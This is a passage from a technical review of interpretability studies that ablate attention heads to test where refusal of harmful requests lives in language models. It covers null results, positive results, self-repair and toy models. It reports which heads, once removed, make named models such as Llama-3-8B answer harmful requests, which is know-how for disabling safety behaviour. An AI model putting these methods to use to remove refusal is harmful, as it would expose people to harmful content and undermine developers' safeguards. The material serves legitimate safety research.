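This is a perfect double dissociation, even though each set contributes 30% of the score on the task that can still be performed without it. The two sets have separable causal roles, because ablating one has a different effect from ablating the other, but neither serves only one task. The result also doesn't show whether refusal is distributed, because P could be a single head or 70 heads that each add 0.2 to the refusal score.

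Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, describes two other ways in which a double dissociation can mislead. The first is that two tasks may share almost all their machinery and differ only in one small component each. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but this does not mean people have separate digestive systems for the two foods. In a model, the first ablation might similarly remove only the last step, which turns the recognition of harm into a refusal, while everything before that step also serves other tasks.

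A double dissociation may also arise because two tasks differ only in their backups. In Chater's example, a person normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. With an injured right hand, the person can't write but can still pick fruit with the left, and with injured legs, the person can't pick fruit but can still write sitting down. Similarly, if maths has a backup for one set of attention heads and refusal has a backup for another, ablating each set separately could produce a double dissociation even though the intact model used both sets equally for both tasks.

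A null result for refusal can contribute to a double dissociation only if the same ablation impairs something else. If zeroing 20 heads leaves refusal intact but cuts maths performance from 80% to 15%, the heads clearly mattered, and either refusal depends on them less than maths does or it has a better backup. A second ablation that impaired refusal but left maths intact would complete the double dissociation. If zeroing the 20 heads changes neither refusal nor maths, there is no dissociation, and the null result is as ambiguous as it was for networks A, B and C.

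## Experiments in which removing heads left refusal intact

Two papers from 2026 report that language models kept refusing harmful requests after researchers removed attention heads. Srivastava and Panda removed up to 20 heads at once in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. This can reveal heads that back each other up, but only among the heads chosen. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon removed every head of a smaller model, but one at a time, which cannot reveal backups. Both papers also examine ways to bypass refusal, but these change the input to many components at once, so they cannot show which heads refusal depends on.

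### Zeroing up to 20 heads at once

Srivastava and Panda reasoned that a model refuses by following its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. These instructions can affect the answer only if some heads carry information from them to the positions where the model writes. Each head's attention weights at a given position add up to 1, so they scored each head by the share that falls on the system prompt:

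score = total attention weight on the system prompt, averaged over the positions of the answer

A head with a score of 0.74 gives the system prompt 74% of its attention on average. Srivastava and Panda averaged the scores over 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and treated the highest-scoring heads as the safety heads.

They then zeroed the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads in each model and gave it 50 HarmBench requests. They sorted the answers into refusals and compliance by searching for stock phrases. In the table, a flip is a request that the intact model refused and the ablated model did not.

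| Model | Heads in the model | Share zeroed at most | Refusals before ablation | Flips at each of the four sizes | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 2% | 39 of 50 | 1 | 13% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1,024 | 2% | 49 of 50 | 1 | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 3% | 50 of 50 | 0 | 7% |

Zeroing 20 heads flipped no more requests than zeroing five. As a control, Srivastava and Panda zeroed 20 heads chosen at random from outside the top group, and this flipped no requests in any model.

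The paper does not report these upper bounds. They come from applying Clopper–Pearson, the method it uses for its other confidence intervals, to the published counts. They show that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the ablation made LLaMA-3-8B comply with 5% of the requests it used to refuse, the researchers would still have seen at most one flip 29% of the time. They would have been much less likely to miss a large effect, since at a true rate of 20% the chance of so few flips would be less than 1 in 4,000.

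Mistral-7B provides the most sensitive test of the three. It refused only 39 of the 50 requests when intact, so some of those refusals were probably marginal, and a small loss of refusal signal could have turned them into compliance. Gemma-2-9B refused every request, and its signal could have fallen a long way without changing any answer.

When neither ablation has much effect, comparing the ranked heads with random ones cannot show whether the ranking picked out heads that matter. Testing that would require a control model like the one described earlier, in which refusal depends on a known head.

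### Whether the ranking found the right heads

Srivastava and Panda conclude that safety is not localised in these heads as removable components. The data support this for the heads they tested, as a claim about large effects. The result is only weak evidence about the rest of the model unless the ranking was a good way to find heads that contribute to refusal, and there are several reasons to doubt that it was.

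The score records a correlation, so a head may attend to the system prompt during a refusal without helping to cause it. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so the request may be enough to trigger a refusal whatever the system prompt says. A simple control would be to delete the system prompt and count refusals again. If the count hardly changed, refusal would not need the heads that carry information from the system prompt, and zeroing them could not show how the model organises refusal.

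Heads also often attend to the start of a text for reasons unrelated to safety. Many give a large share of their attention to an early token that means very little, which *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls an attention sink. The system prompt comes first in the input, so Srivastava and Panda's score includes any attention to a sink at the first position.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports single-head ablations in three models, scored on a test of general knowledge. Removing sink heads, those that attended most to the first token, consistently had minimal effect. If some of Srivastava and Panda's 20 heads are sink heads, zeroing them would do little regardless of how the model computes refusal. Sink heads can affect performance, though. In the multimodal models of *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy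 in Omni-LLMs* (2026), ablating heads with similar sink scores had opposite effects. A head's effect depends on both where it attends and the values it writes, and the sink score doesn't measure those values.

The 20 heads selected in LLaMA-3-8B give further grounds for doubt. Nine are in the first layer, where heads process individual tokens before the model has combined any of them into phrases. These heads can pass on words from the system prompt, but they cannot draw on an earlier judgement that the request is harmful. Attention to the system prompt is also low at the bottom of the list, where the 20th head gives it only 23%. If the system prompt made up a quarter of the text, a head that spread its attention evenly would give it 25%, which is more than six of the top 20 do.

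The three models also differ in where their high-scoring heads are. LLaMA-3-8B's top 20 occupy seven layers, while Gemma-2-9B's occupy 14, which is why Srivastava and Panda describe Gemma's safety attention as distributed. But the layer counts only show where the heads that attend to the system prompt are, and refusal may not depend on those heads. The ablation gave nearly the same result in both models.

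Choosing heads by what they attend to can identify heads that affect refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) removed heads that attend strongly to an empty section reserved for the model's reasoning, which lowered refusal more than removing random heads did.

Other methods choose heads using measures more closely related to refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses a direction in the residual stream associated with refusal, and reports that ablating certain heads chosen this way seriously degraded safety. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used optimisation to find a set of components whose removal almost eliminated refusal. The set contained about 3% of the heads, not many more than Srivastava and Panda's 2%, but it also included 0.79% of the neurons. Because of those neurons, and because the models differ, the comparison is not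 a clean test of the two rankings. Still, a null result for one group of 20 heads does not show what would happen if another group of similar size were removed.

### Whether other components compensated

Srivastava and Panda write that refusal survived because the rest of the network compensates for the missing heads. In their abstract, they attribute this to the residual stream, but any compensation has to come from the heads and MLPs that write to the stream.

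The paper cites earlier work on redundancy in transformers but reports no measurement of what the remaining components did after the ablation. Compensation is therefore an inference from the null result, which has at least two other explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a graded measure of the refusal signal and a record of each component's output before and after the ablation.

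| Explanation | Refusal signal at the last layer | Output of the remaining components |
|---|---|---|
| The heads did not contribute to refusal | Unchanged | No change that affects refusal |
| The heads contributed, but the rest was already enough | Lower | Little changed |
| Later components compensated | Partly or fully restored | Larger contributions to refusal than before |

All three explanations predict the same number of refusals, but only the last involves self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a direct way to look for self-repair by removing the main components and seeing which previously weak ones become important.

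Srivastava and Panda used only zero ablation and left mean ablation to future work. Zeroing leaves no signal of harm in the ablated heads, but zero is an arbitrary value, and its effect on the answer can't be predicted. If zeroing made the model more likely to refuse any request, it could hide a loss of the ability to recognise harm. Giving the ablated model harmless requests would test for this. Repeating the experiment with another replacement value would also help. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this, repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

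### Ablating every head of a small model

Kwon's experiment avoids the problem of ranking because it tested every head. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 28 layers of 12 heads each and refused every harmful request in the paper's baseline test. Kwon zeroed each of the 336 heads in turn throughout the answer, and the refusal rate never fell.

The paper does not give the number of requests in this sweep, so readers cannot calculate how large an effect could have gone unnoticed. With no flips, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate for each head would be about 7% for 50 requests and about 21% for 16.

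A bug could also explain why ablating each of 336 heads had exactly zero effect. Researchers ablate a head with a hook, which is code that intercepts a component's output while the model runs and replaces it. If the hook never ran, the model would keep refusing. To check, Kwon ablated all the heads in a layer together as a positive control, and refusal stayed at 100%.

The control experiment removed a whole layer of attention and left refusal intact. This didn't establish whether the ablation hook worked, because nobody knew whether losing that layer would break refusal. The result was equally likely if the hook was broken or if it worked and the model could refuse without that layer.

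Kwon confirmed that the ablations took effect by checking the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. Zeroing a single head moved the vector of logits by a distance of about 23, and zeroing all the attention in layer 12 moved it by about 123. If the hook had never run, the logits would not have changed.

The logit check does not show that the ablation was strong. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. If the change were spread evenly over all of them, a distance of 23 would be about 0.06 per token, which would hardly affect the choice of the next word. The change may instead have been concentrated on a few tokens, but we cannot tell which ones from the total distance. It would be more informative to measure the change in the logits of words that typically begin a refusal.

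Kwon's sweep rules out a possibility that Srivastava and Panda's experiment leaves open, which is that refusal in this model depends on a single head with no backup, as in network C. If it did, zeroing that head would have broken refusal. No head is therefore necessary on its own, at least for the requests tested. The result fits network A, with its many small contributions, and network B, with its backup pair, equally well.

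There are 56,280 pairs among 336 heads. Ablating a whole layer tests all the pairs within it, but doing this for all 28 layers would cover only 1,848 pairs, or about 3% of the total. Backups in different layers, such as a later head that takes over from an earlier one, would go undetected.

Kwon also tested Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters and heavier safety training, by ablating the attention in each of its 40 layers separately. Only ablating the first layer's attention had a substantial effect. The model then refused 11 of 16 requests instead of all 16, but its text also became more repetitive. These results make it less likely that the small model's result was peculiar to its size. However, 16 requests is a small sample, and ablating one layer at a time could not have detected a backup in another layer.

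### Gibberish that looks like compliance

Kwon then removed the small model's attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. The count of refusal phrases dropped to zero as soon as the first layer was removed. From this count alone, refusal appeared to depend on that layer. The result also seemed to conflict with the earlier control, in which the model still refused everything without the attention in layer 12.

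Reading the answers showed that the conflict arose because the model was producing strings of unrelated words, such as "silly silly noble glorious", which contain neither refusal phrases nor harmful information. With all of its attention layers removed, it produced the same string whether the request was harmful or harmless.

Only attention moves information between positions, so without it the model's first word depends only on the last token of the input. That token is normally part of the standard formatting around the request, so it is the same every time. Each later word depends only on the one before it. Because Kwon's model always chose the token with the highest logit, it had to produce the same string for every request.

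Kwon therefore counts an ablation as removing refusal only if the model goes from refusing harmful requests to answering them coherently, and its answers to harmless requests are not comparably damaged. A phrase search cannot test for this because it gives the same result for very different kinds of answer.

| Answers after the ablation | Result of the phrase search | State of refusal |
|---|---|---|
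| Refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | Refusal | Intact |
| Refuses every request | Refusal | Unclear, since the model no longer separates harmful from harmless |
| Opens with a refusal phrase, then gives the harmful content | Refusal | Lost |
| Gives the harmful content fluently | Compliance | Lost |
| Produces gibberish | Compliance | Unclear, since the model cannot answer anything |

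Gibberish adds false flips to the count, so it cannot explain why Srivastava and Panda found so few. Counting too many responses as refusals could explain the low number, and Srivastava and Panda acknowledge that their phrase search may do this.

The one flip in Mistral-7B and the one in LLaMA-3-8B are too few to show a trend, and either could be a garbled or unusually phrased answer rather than a real loss of refusal.

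### The untested MLPs

Neither experiment removed any MLPs, and Srivastava and Panda's largest ablation left at least 97% of the heads in their models working. Kwon concludes that refusal is distributed and redundant, partly because of separate results about directions in the residual stream, but acknowledges that a compact mechanism could still exist among the MLP neurons.

Such a mechanism would fit the head sweep results if several heads gave the MLPs similar information about the request, since losing any one of those heads would then make little difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 28 MLPs, compared with 336 heads, so a researcher could ablate each MLP in far less time. They would need to read the outputs carefully, because an MLP is a much larger part of the model than a head, and removing one is more likely to produce gibberish.

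There is direct evidence that MLPs contribute to the refusal signal. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) treated each layer's attention as one component and its MLP as another. They searched four models for a limited set of components in which suppressing the signal would weaken refusal almost as much as suppressing it everywhere.

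| Model | Attention components in the set | MLPs in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 | 8 |

MLPs outnumbered attention components in every set, although the largest individual contributions came from attention. Siu and colleagues did not test the models that Srivastava and Panda or Kwon used, and other sets would also work. But if refusal in those models has a similar basis, zeroing only heads leaves most of the components that produce the signal in place.

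## Experiments in which removing heads changed refusal

In several other studies, models stopped refusing harmful requests after researchers ablated a small share of the models' attention heads. Some of these studies used LLaMA-3-8B, which kept refusing when Srivastava and Panda zeroed 20 of its heads. If all of these results are right, the effect on refusal must depend on which heads researchers remove or how they remove them.

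### One to five heads in Llama-2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ranked the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two models with 1,024 heads each and the same base model. For a given request, they scored each head by how much its ablation changed the model's probabilities for the next token:

score = Σ p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)]

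Here p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model, q(t) is its probability with the head ablated, and the sum covers all tokens. The score is zero if the ablation changes nothing. Because the intact model nearly always starts a refusal, a high score suggests that the head helps produce the refusal.

Ablating the top-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 4% to 64%. For Vicuna, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

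These figures alone don't show that refusal depends on a few heads, because Zhou and colleagues picked a new head for each request. Suppose that ablating any one head has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping a request because of some quirk in its wording. With 1,024 heads to choose from, at least one would flip the request 64% of the time, even if no head mattered in general.

Zhou and colleagues also ranked heads by how much ablating each one changed the model's internal activations across a collection of requests, and then ablated the same heads for every request. They ablated a head either by making it attend evenly to all earlier positions, so that it output an average over them, or by shrinking its output almost to zero. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, that Llama-2 answered.

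| Choice of heads | Ablation | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all requests | Even attention | +58 | +65 | +68 | +62 | +63 |
| Same for all requests | Near-zero output | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| New for each request | Even attention | +62 | +46 | +39 | +52 | +52 |
| New for each request | Near-zero output | +3 | +18 | +41 | +45 | +44 |

Forcing a single head to attend evenly raised harmful answers by 58 points across the whole collection of requests, an increase that quirks of wording cannot explain. When Zhou and colleagues did this to each of the 1,024 heads separately, only a few had much effect, and the same ones stood out in two collections of requests. When they changed several heads together, the effect usually peaked at about three. With more, the model began to produce nonsense, which they counted as harmless.

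The scoring probably understates the effect. It counted any answer that contained a phrase from a long list as a refusal, and the list included "However" and "In fact", which can also appear in harmful answers.

Shrinking the heads' output almost to zero had no effect when the same heads were used for every request. This null result comes from the ablation closest to Srivastava and Panda's, in the same model where one head had seemed important. The other ablation's blurred average may have given later layers misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In that case, bad information from the head can break refusal even though refusal does not need the head's normal output. Alternatively, the two ablations may have targeted different heads, since each produced its own ranking and the two top tens hardly overlapped. Applying both ablations to the same head would help distinguish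 these explanations.

By contrast, the effects grew in the near-zero results for heads chosen request by request. Removing the first head added 3 points, the second 15 and the third 23. Backups would produce this growth, but so could many small contributions, because each loss brings the refusal score closer to the threshold.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the safety-trained model's attention weights with those of its base model, which had no safety training, and left its other weights unchanged. The model stayed almost as safe. The changes that safety training made to the heads were therefore mostly unnecessary for refusal, even though disrupting one head could break refusal. A natural explanation is that these heads learned a general function before safety training, such as carrying information about the request to the answer, and that the MLPs learned to turn this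 information into a refusal.

The ablations slightly lowered Llama-2's scores on five standard tests of reading, common sense and science. This is only a single dissociation, since no second ablation lowered those scores substantially while leaving refusal intact.

### Removing up to 200 heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports much larger ablations in four models: Llama-2, Llama-3 and two versions of Qwen, with seven or eight billion parameters each. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly each one writes along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average residual stream on harmful requests and on harmless ones:

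score = |head output · refusal direction| / length of the refusal direction

In one experiment, researchers ranked the heads separately for each of 50 harmful requests, removed the outputs of the highest-scoring ones, and used Llama Guard to judge whether the model's answers were harmful. Removing a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama-3 gave a fluent harmful answer with 50 heads (5%) removed.

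When more heads are removed, damage to refusal becomes hard to distinguish from general damage. The older Qwen model began to say that it was sorry but did not understand the request. Such replies made up 0% of its answers with 50 heads removed, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A phrase search would count them as refusals because they begin with an apology, so the results could make the model look safer again as it lost more heads. The researchers attribute these answers to uncertainty or incoherence, not to a recovery of safety. They stopped at 200 heads because the models' answers had become too short or garbled to use.

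The vague answers resemble the refusals a model gives when it lacks the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared those refusals with safety refusals in six models. The internal shift from answering to refusing pointed in similar directions for both kinds, with similarity peaking at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. An ablation might therefore disrupt a model's recognition of harm but leave a general tendency to decline, although nobody has tested whether this happened in Qwen.

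The highest-ranked heads were in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues' most important head in Llama-2 was near the start. The two rankings may reflect different stages of the same process. A head scores highly on the refusal direction only if it writes along that direction. An early head that supplies information to later heads may write very little along it and still be essential.

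### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

The same researchers then tried to make refusal less dependent on a few heads. They trained each model further on 256 harmful instructions paired with the model's own responses and switched off a random half of the heads at each training step. They also trained it on harmless instructions with all heads working, to preserve its other abilities.

The toy networks show why this method should spread refusal across heads. It doubles the output of the heads that remain, which keeps the average total the same. In network C, one head supplies the whole refusal score of 20, so the score falls to zero in the half of training steps where that head is missing. In network A, about 50 of the 100 contributing heads remain and each now adds 0.4, so the score stays close to 20, above the threshold of 10. Training therefore penalises a network like C and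 leaves one like A almost unchanged.

After the extra training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed more of the top-ranked heads. General abilities changed little. The rate of false refusals fell slightly in three of the models and rose by two percentage points in Llama-2, so the models had not simply learned to refuse more often.

This supports the claim that refusal had spread, but the comparison was with the original models, which had no extra training. Extra safety training might have raised the total refusal score without spreading refusal across more heads. If it had doubled every head's contribution, for example, a researcher would have to remove more heads to bring the score below 10. Giving another model the same extra training with every head switched on would test this. Even if refusal did spread, the model may have gained several complete backups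 instead of many small contributions, since both would survive the random loss of half the heads.

If the researchers' interpretation is right, training determines how widely refusal is distributed, and a few hundred examples can change it. A null result would then apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Lashley could expect different rats to have much the same cortex, but a developer can reorganise refusal in a model by training it further.

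### Heads that work against refusal

Ablating some heads makes a model refuse more. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. When poorly aligned models were given harmful requests, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The models apparently detected that the requests were harmful but complied anyway.

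To find the cause of the drop, Yin, Leong and colleagues fed each head's output at that point into the classifier separately. Most heads had little effect or counted towards refusal, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, counted strongly against it. Ablating about 3% of heads, chosen in this way, reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10%. For comparison, two of the intact models gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench.

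Gibberish answers could exaggerate this result, because a judge that looks for harmful content would count them as safe. The researchers tried to prevent gibberish by keeping the overall size of the attention output stable and ablating no more than 3% of heads when they generated answers. They acknowledge that the ablation could still impair other abilities.

Brain lesions can also improve a function. Removing the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain makes the cat ignore objects on the opposite side. In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague also removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, and the cats began responding to those objects again. The usual explanation is that this colliculus had been inhibiting the one on the other side. The cats had kept the ability after the first lesion but could not use it, much as the reasoning models seemed to detect harm without acting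 on it. The comparison is limited because the cats' problem came from an earlier lesion, whereas nobody had damaged the reasoning models.

Multiple-choice questions may involve a related conflict. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about dangerous subjects that it usually refused in open-ended form. When asked to reply with a single letter, it almost always answered. They then ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability that the model would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals do, rose from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

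This is a small change in one token's probability, and the model still usually chose a letter. Some increase might be expected anyway, since the correct letter's probability fell by about 12 points and the probability of other tokens had to rise. The result also did not appear in a second model, Qwen3-8B.

Ablation can also give a null result when some of the removed heads promote refusal and others oppose it. Suppose a researcher ablates 20 heads, some of which add a total of 6 to the refusal score while the others subtract 6. The score stays the same and the model refuses as before, even though the heads were influencing refusal. Srivastava and Panda's ranking could easily select such a mixture because it measures where a head attends rather than what it writes. The ranking in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* could too, because it uses the absolute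 size of a head's contribution, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal ranks as highly as one that pushes equally strongly for it.

### Groups of heads in different layers

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, tested whether the effect of ablating heads depends on how they are spread across layers. The main behavioural experiment used Phi-4-mini, which has 768 heads. Two people labelled each answer as a refusal or not, without knowing which heads Frank had targeted, and agreed on 194 of 198.

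| Heads targeted in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The strongest single head | 32 |
| Five heads in one layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 |
| Ten top-ranked heads in several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Testing only single heads or single layers would have given a null result, like the one Kwon reported for Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, Frank's ten heads were the top-ranked ones, so the result may depend partly on their importance and not only on their spread. The labels also group harmful answers with garbled ones, since neither is a refusal.

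The ranking required several tests because the heads that trigger refusal can be hard to find. In Qwen3-8B, Frank identified a head in the middle of the model that directly contributed less than 1% of the refusal signal, ranking 292nd of 1,152 heads. Yet ablating it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. A researcher who ranked heads by direct contribution would probably have left it out.

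Frank's results varied between models. In Gemma-2-2B, targeting all the groups of heads together reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. Frank also compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families. In every pair, the strongest single head had less effect on an internal measure in the larger model, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. Null results from single heads may therefore be more common in larger models.

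In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They looked for heads that respond to harmful requests but become less active when an attack gets past the model's safeguards, and found them concentrated in the early layers. Suppressing eight of these heads raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0% to over 95%.

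Other heads, in the middle layers, stayed active even when an attack succeeded. Removing them weakened the model's internal signal of harm. The early and middle heads therefore seem to have different roles, and an active signal of harm does not guarantee a refusal.

### Comparing the positive and null results

The studies differ in so many ways that no single pair of them isolates the cause of the disagreement.

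| Study | Model | Basis for choosing heads | Number removed | Type of ablation | Scoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Panda | Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Attention to the system prompt | 5 to 20 | Zero | Phrase search | At most one refusal lost per model |
| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | None; every head tested | 1 at a time | Zero | Phrase search | No refusals lost |
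| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Change in activations over a whole collection | 1 to 5 | Even attention | Phrase search, gibberish counted as harmless | Harmful answers up 58 to 72 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | Same measure, separate ranking | 1 to 5 | Near-zero output | As above | Change of −1 to +3 points |
| *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* | Two Llama and two Qwen models | Output along the refusal direction, for each request | Up to 200 | Output removed | Llama Guard | Many more harmful answers; vague answers in one Qwen model |
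| Yin, Han and Li | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Less active during successful attacks | 8 | Suppression | Attack success rate | Harmful answers up from 0% to over 95% |
| Frank | Phi-4-mini | Several internal tests | 10 | Intervention on a group | Human labels | Refusals down from 33 to 8 out of 33 |
| Frank | Gemma-2-2B | Several internal tests | All groups together | Intervention on a group | Automated | Refusals down from 30 to 29 out of 30 |
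| Yin, Leong and colleagues | Reasoning models | Push against refusal | About 3% | Zero, with rescaling | Llama Guard | Harmful answers down to below 10% |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Push towards an answer letter | 10 | Zero and mean | Probability of "I" as the first token | Up from under 1% to about 5% |

The number of heads removed cannot be the whole explanation, because Srivastava and Panda removed more heads than Yin, Han and Li did, and far more than the single head that was enough in Llama-2. The use of phrase searches can't be the whole explanation either, since Zhou and colleagues used one and found large effects.

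Zhou and colleagues found that choosing heads separately for each request can make a large difference. Reducing three heads' outputs to near zero raised harmful answers by 41 points when the heads were chosen for each request, but had no effect when they were chosen for the whole collection. Srivastava and Panda used a single list for every request, which could miss most of the relevant heads if different requests depend on different ones.

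The evidence on whether the type of ablation matters is mixed. In Llama-2, spreading heads' attention evenly had far more effect than scaling their output to near zero, but the two methods were applied to largely different heads. Epifantsev and colleagues applied zero and mean ablation to the same ten heads and got similar results, though the effect they measured was small.

The system prompt may also affect the results. Zhou and colleagues normally omitted it because its instructions can make even a model without safety training refuse. When they restored Llama-2's official prompt and format, the intact model answered no harmful requests, and ablation raised the share answered to just over 30%, about half the effect they saw without the prompt. The prompt's instructions may therefore preserve some refusal when ablation weakens the trained behavior. Srivastava and Panda used a safety prompt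 throughout, which would have made refusal harder to break.

The most direct test of the ranking would use one model, one type of ablation and one set of requests. LLaMA-3-8B is the obvious choice because it appears in both the positive and the null results. A researcher could zero the 20 heads from Srivastava and Panda, 20 ranked by the refusal direction, the eight that Yin, Han and Li identified, and random groups of the same sizes. None of the studies in the table makes this comparison.

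### Whether number or identity matters more

The heads of Llama-2 are far from interchangeable. Spreading one head's attention evenly across tokens had a large effect on refusal, while doing the same to most of the others had almost none.

The results for Phi-4-mini support the same conclusion. Removing the group of 26 heads reduced refusal no more than removing the group of ten. It left 14 refusals out of 33, compared with 8 for the smaller group, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The larger group may have included heads that oppose refusal, which Frank also found in this model.

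The same pattern occurs outside safety. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a translation model kept 92% of its performance with 17% of its heads. The researchers removed the least important heads first and rechecked the rest after each removal, in case some had become more important.

Removing small random groups of heads reveals little when most heads are dispensable. If refusal in a model with 1,024 heads depended on eight of them, a random group of 20 would include at least one of the eight only about 15% of the time. The result of Srivastava and Panda's random control is therefore as consistent with refusal depending on eight heads as with it depending on hundreds of small contributors. Epifantsev and colleagues' random control is more informative because removing their chosen heads did have an effect.

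The rise in harmful answers between 50 and 200 removed heads could reflect mass action but doesn't establish it. The researchers removed heads in order of rank, so each larger group contained all the heads in the smaller ones. If three heads were responsible for refusal and ranked 10th, 40th and 90th for one request but differently for another, the average rate of harmful answers would still rise gradually. A test of mass action would need to remove random groups of heads of increasing size.

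## How transformers compensate for a removed component

A model might keep refusing after researchers ablate important heads because its other components compensate for the loss. Srivastava and Panda explained their null result this way without measuring any compensation. Other researchers have measured it, mostly in tasks such as recalling a fact or choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and they disagree about how it works.

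### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head can raise a token's logit in two ways. It can write something to the residual stream that raises the logit directly, or it can supply information that later components use. The direct effect counts only the first, with every other component's output held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the head and lets all the later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

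self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "I", the token that begins most of a model's refusals. Ablating the head removes this direct effect, a change of −2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.6, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so the rest of the model made up 70% of the loss. If the logit falls by 2.5, self-repair is −0.5. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components work less well without the head.

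### Backup heads and erasers

Kevin Wang and colleagues described an early case of compensation in 2022, when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, the model lost little of its preference for the right name, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied it more strongly.

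McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and used resample ablation on one whole attention layer or one MLP at a time. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

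Restoring 70% of the lost contribution could be enough to preserve refusal. In the toy model, if the ablated heads had supplied an entire refusal score of 20, restoring 70% would bring the score to 14, which is still above the threshold of 10, so the number of refusals would not change.

These figures apply to components that act on the output directly. Ablating early layers had large total effects in McGrath and colleagues' model, but those layers had almost no direct effect for later layers to compensate for. Nine of the 20 heads that Srivastava and Panda removed from LLaMA-3-8B are in its first layer, so this measure of self-repair would reveal little about them.

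Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. For many heads in the later layers of several models, they found self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removed head. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain self-repair.

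In one mechanism, MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, the net contribution is 0.6. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and self-repair is 1.4, as in the first example. But no other component has taken over the head's function. Different neurons did this on different text. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten contributing most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

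An eraser like this and a true backup can produce the same self-repair, but they imply different things about where refusal is located. In the toy model below, a head adds 10 to the refusal score and has one partner, either an eraser or a backup. The eraser subtracts 7 while the head is working, and the backup adds 7 only when the head is missing. The rest of the model adds 12 in the eraser case and 5 in the backup case.

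| Ablated | Partner is an eraser | Partner is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 7 + 12 = 15, refuses | 10 + 0 + 5 = 15, refuses |
| The head | 0 + 0 + 12 = 12, refuses | 0 + 7 + 5 = 12, refuses |
| The partner | 10 + 12 = 22, refuses | 10 + 5 = 15, refuses |
| Both | 12, refuses | 5, complies |

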